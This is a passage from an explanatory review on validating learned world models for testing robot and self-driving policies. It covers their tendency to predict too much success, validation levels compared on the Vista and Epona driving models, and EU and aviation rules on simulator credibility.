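The team also searched for small changes in a scene that caused a large drop in success rate. In 60 such cases tested with all seven models, the models underestimated the drop 95% of the time. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. Such errors matter more for safety than an error in the average success rate,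 because engineers need to know where a policy stops working.

### Why world models predict too much success

Training data are a likely cause of this optimism. Robot recordings mostly show people or policies completing tasks, so a model may learn to expect a successful grasp when a hand moves towards a cup, even if the hand is slightly off course. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful simulated demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. In one group of tasks, a published model rated 79% of the failures as likely successes. It was no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

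The team then retrained the model on altered runs of both kinds. The share of failures rated as successes fell to 30%, but the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In another group of tasks, the original model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated almost every success as a failure. A model that predicted failure every time would get a perfect score on a test that counts only missed failures.

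The method also helped on a physical arm that picked up and moved a cup. The researchers compared each predicted outcome with recordings of a real success and a real failure. A world model retrained only on successful demonstrations made predictions that looked more like the success for 27 of 30 failing actions. Including failures in the retraining clearly improved this, to 10 of 30, but a test that makes a third of failures look like successes still gives a lot of false confidence.

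Engineers can also push a world model towards bad outcomes. *StressDream* (2026) adjusts the random noise from which a video model generates frames so that they show a specified event, such as a spill, that ordinary sampling misses. It does not produce events that are implausible under the model, such as a spill from a closed bag. Engineers can therefore use it to find dangers to test on the real machine. They cannot use it to estimate how often those dangers happen, because it deliberately makes them more common. It may also miss any danger the model has never learned.

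World models can be useful without replacing real tests. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses one to detect failures of two-armed robots. Such detection could make real trials more informative, but it provides no evidence that failures predicted in generated video also happen in reality.

### Testing the simulator before the policy

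*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) argues that engineers must validate a world model before they use it to evaluate a policy. A conventional simulator has separate parts, such as a tyre model and a lidar model, which engineers can check against physics or recorded data. A world model learns everything together from recordings, usually of competent drivers. It may therefore be least reliable when a policy does something those drivers rarely did, such as steering towards a kerb, and accuracy matters most for safety testing in those situations.

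Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

- *Level 0:* the video looks realistic and stays coherent.
- *Level 1:* different commands produce correspondingly different videos.
- *Level 2:* the developers state the conditions and length of time for which the model is valid, and the system detects and refuses anything outside them.
- *Level 3:* engineers can tell whether a failure came from the model or from the policy.
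- *Level 4:* within the stated conditions, results in the model correlate with real results.

They applied parts of the first three levels to two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips. A separate network estimated the car's path in each generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Commanded manoeuvre carried out | 33% | 54% |
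| Average distance from commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before average path error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced the more realistic video but followed commands less well. The car in the braking example takes 2.5 seconds to stop, so Vista would exceed the permitted error before the car stopped. Epona would stay within it, but an error of 1.8 m would use up most of the car's 2 m margin. The path-estimating network adds some error, averaging 0.77 m on real clips.

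The levels are a useful checklist, though Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether they are sufficient or in the right order. The top level has the weakness described above, because results can correlate almost perfectly even when the model greatly understates the failure rate. The paired counts of passes and failures described earlier would be better evidence for a safety claim.

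### What authorities and safety cases ask for

Established procedures for validating simulators were designed for conventional simulators. They require developers to show that a simulator is accurate enough for a declared use and to state the conditions in which their claims hold. Oefinger and colleagues adapt these two principles. They report that a 2024 white paper from the engineering association IEEE mentions world models as an emerging technology but sets no criteria for accepting their results.

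Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how fully automated vehicles obtain approval in the EU. It allows virtual tests as part of the evidence, but the manufacturer must demonstrate that the simulator is credible. The credibility assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces reference data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits its purpose.

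Aviation guidance puts more emphasis on the data used to develop a network. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. Developers who trained a network on rendered runways would have to show that the images represent what the aircraft's camera will record, however many images they used.

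SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with radar and a camera. It uses a neural network to recognise them in the camera image, and it also checks for images unlike those the network was trained on. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete argument that the recognition component is safe enough under a narrow set of conditions. The system was tested in an industrial simulator, and the paper limits its safety claim to that simulator. Making the same claim about a car would require testing both the network and the check for unfamiliar images again with a real camera, in enough real runs to support the claimed failure rate.
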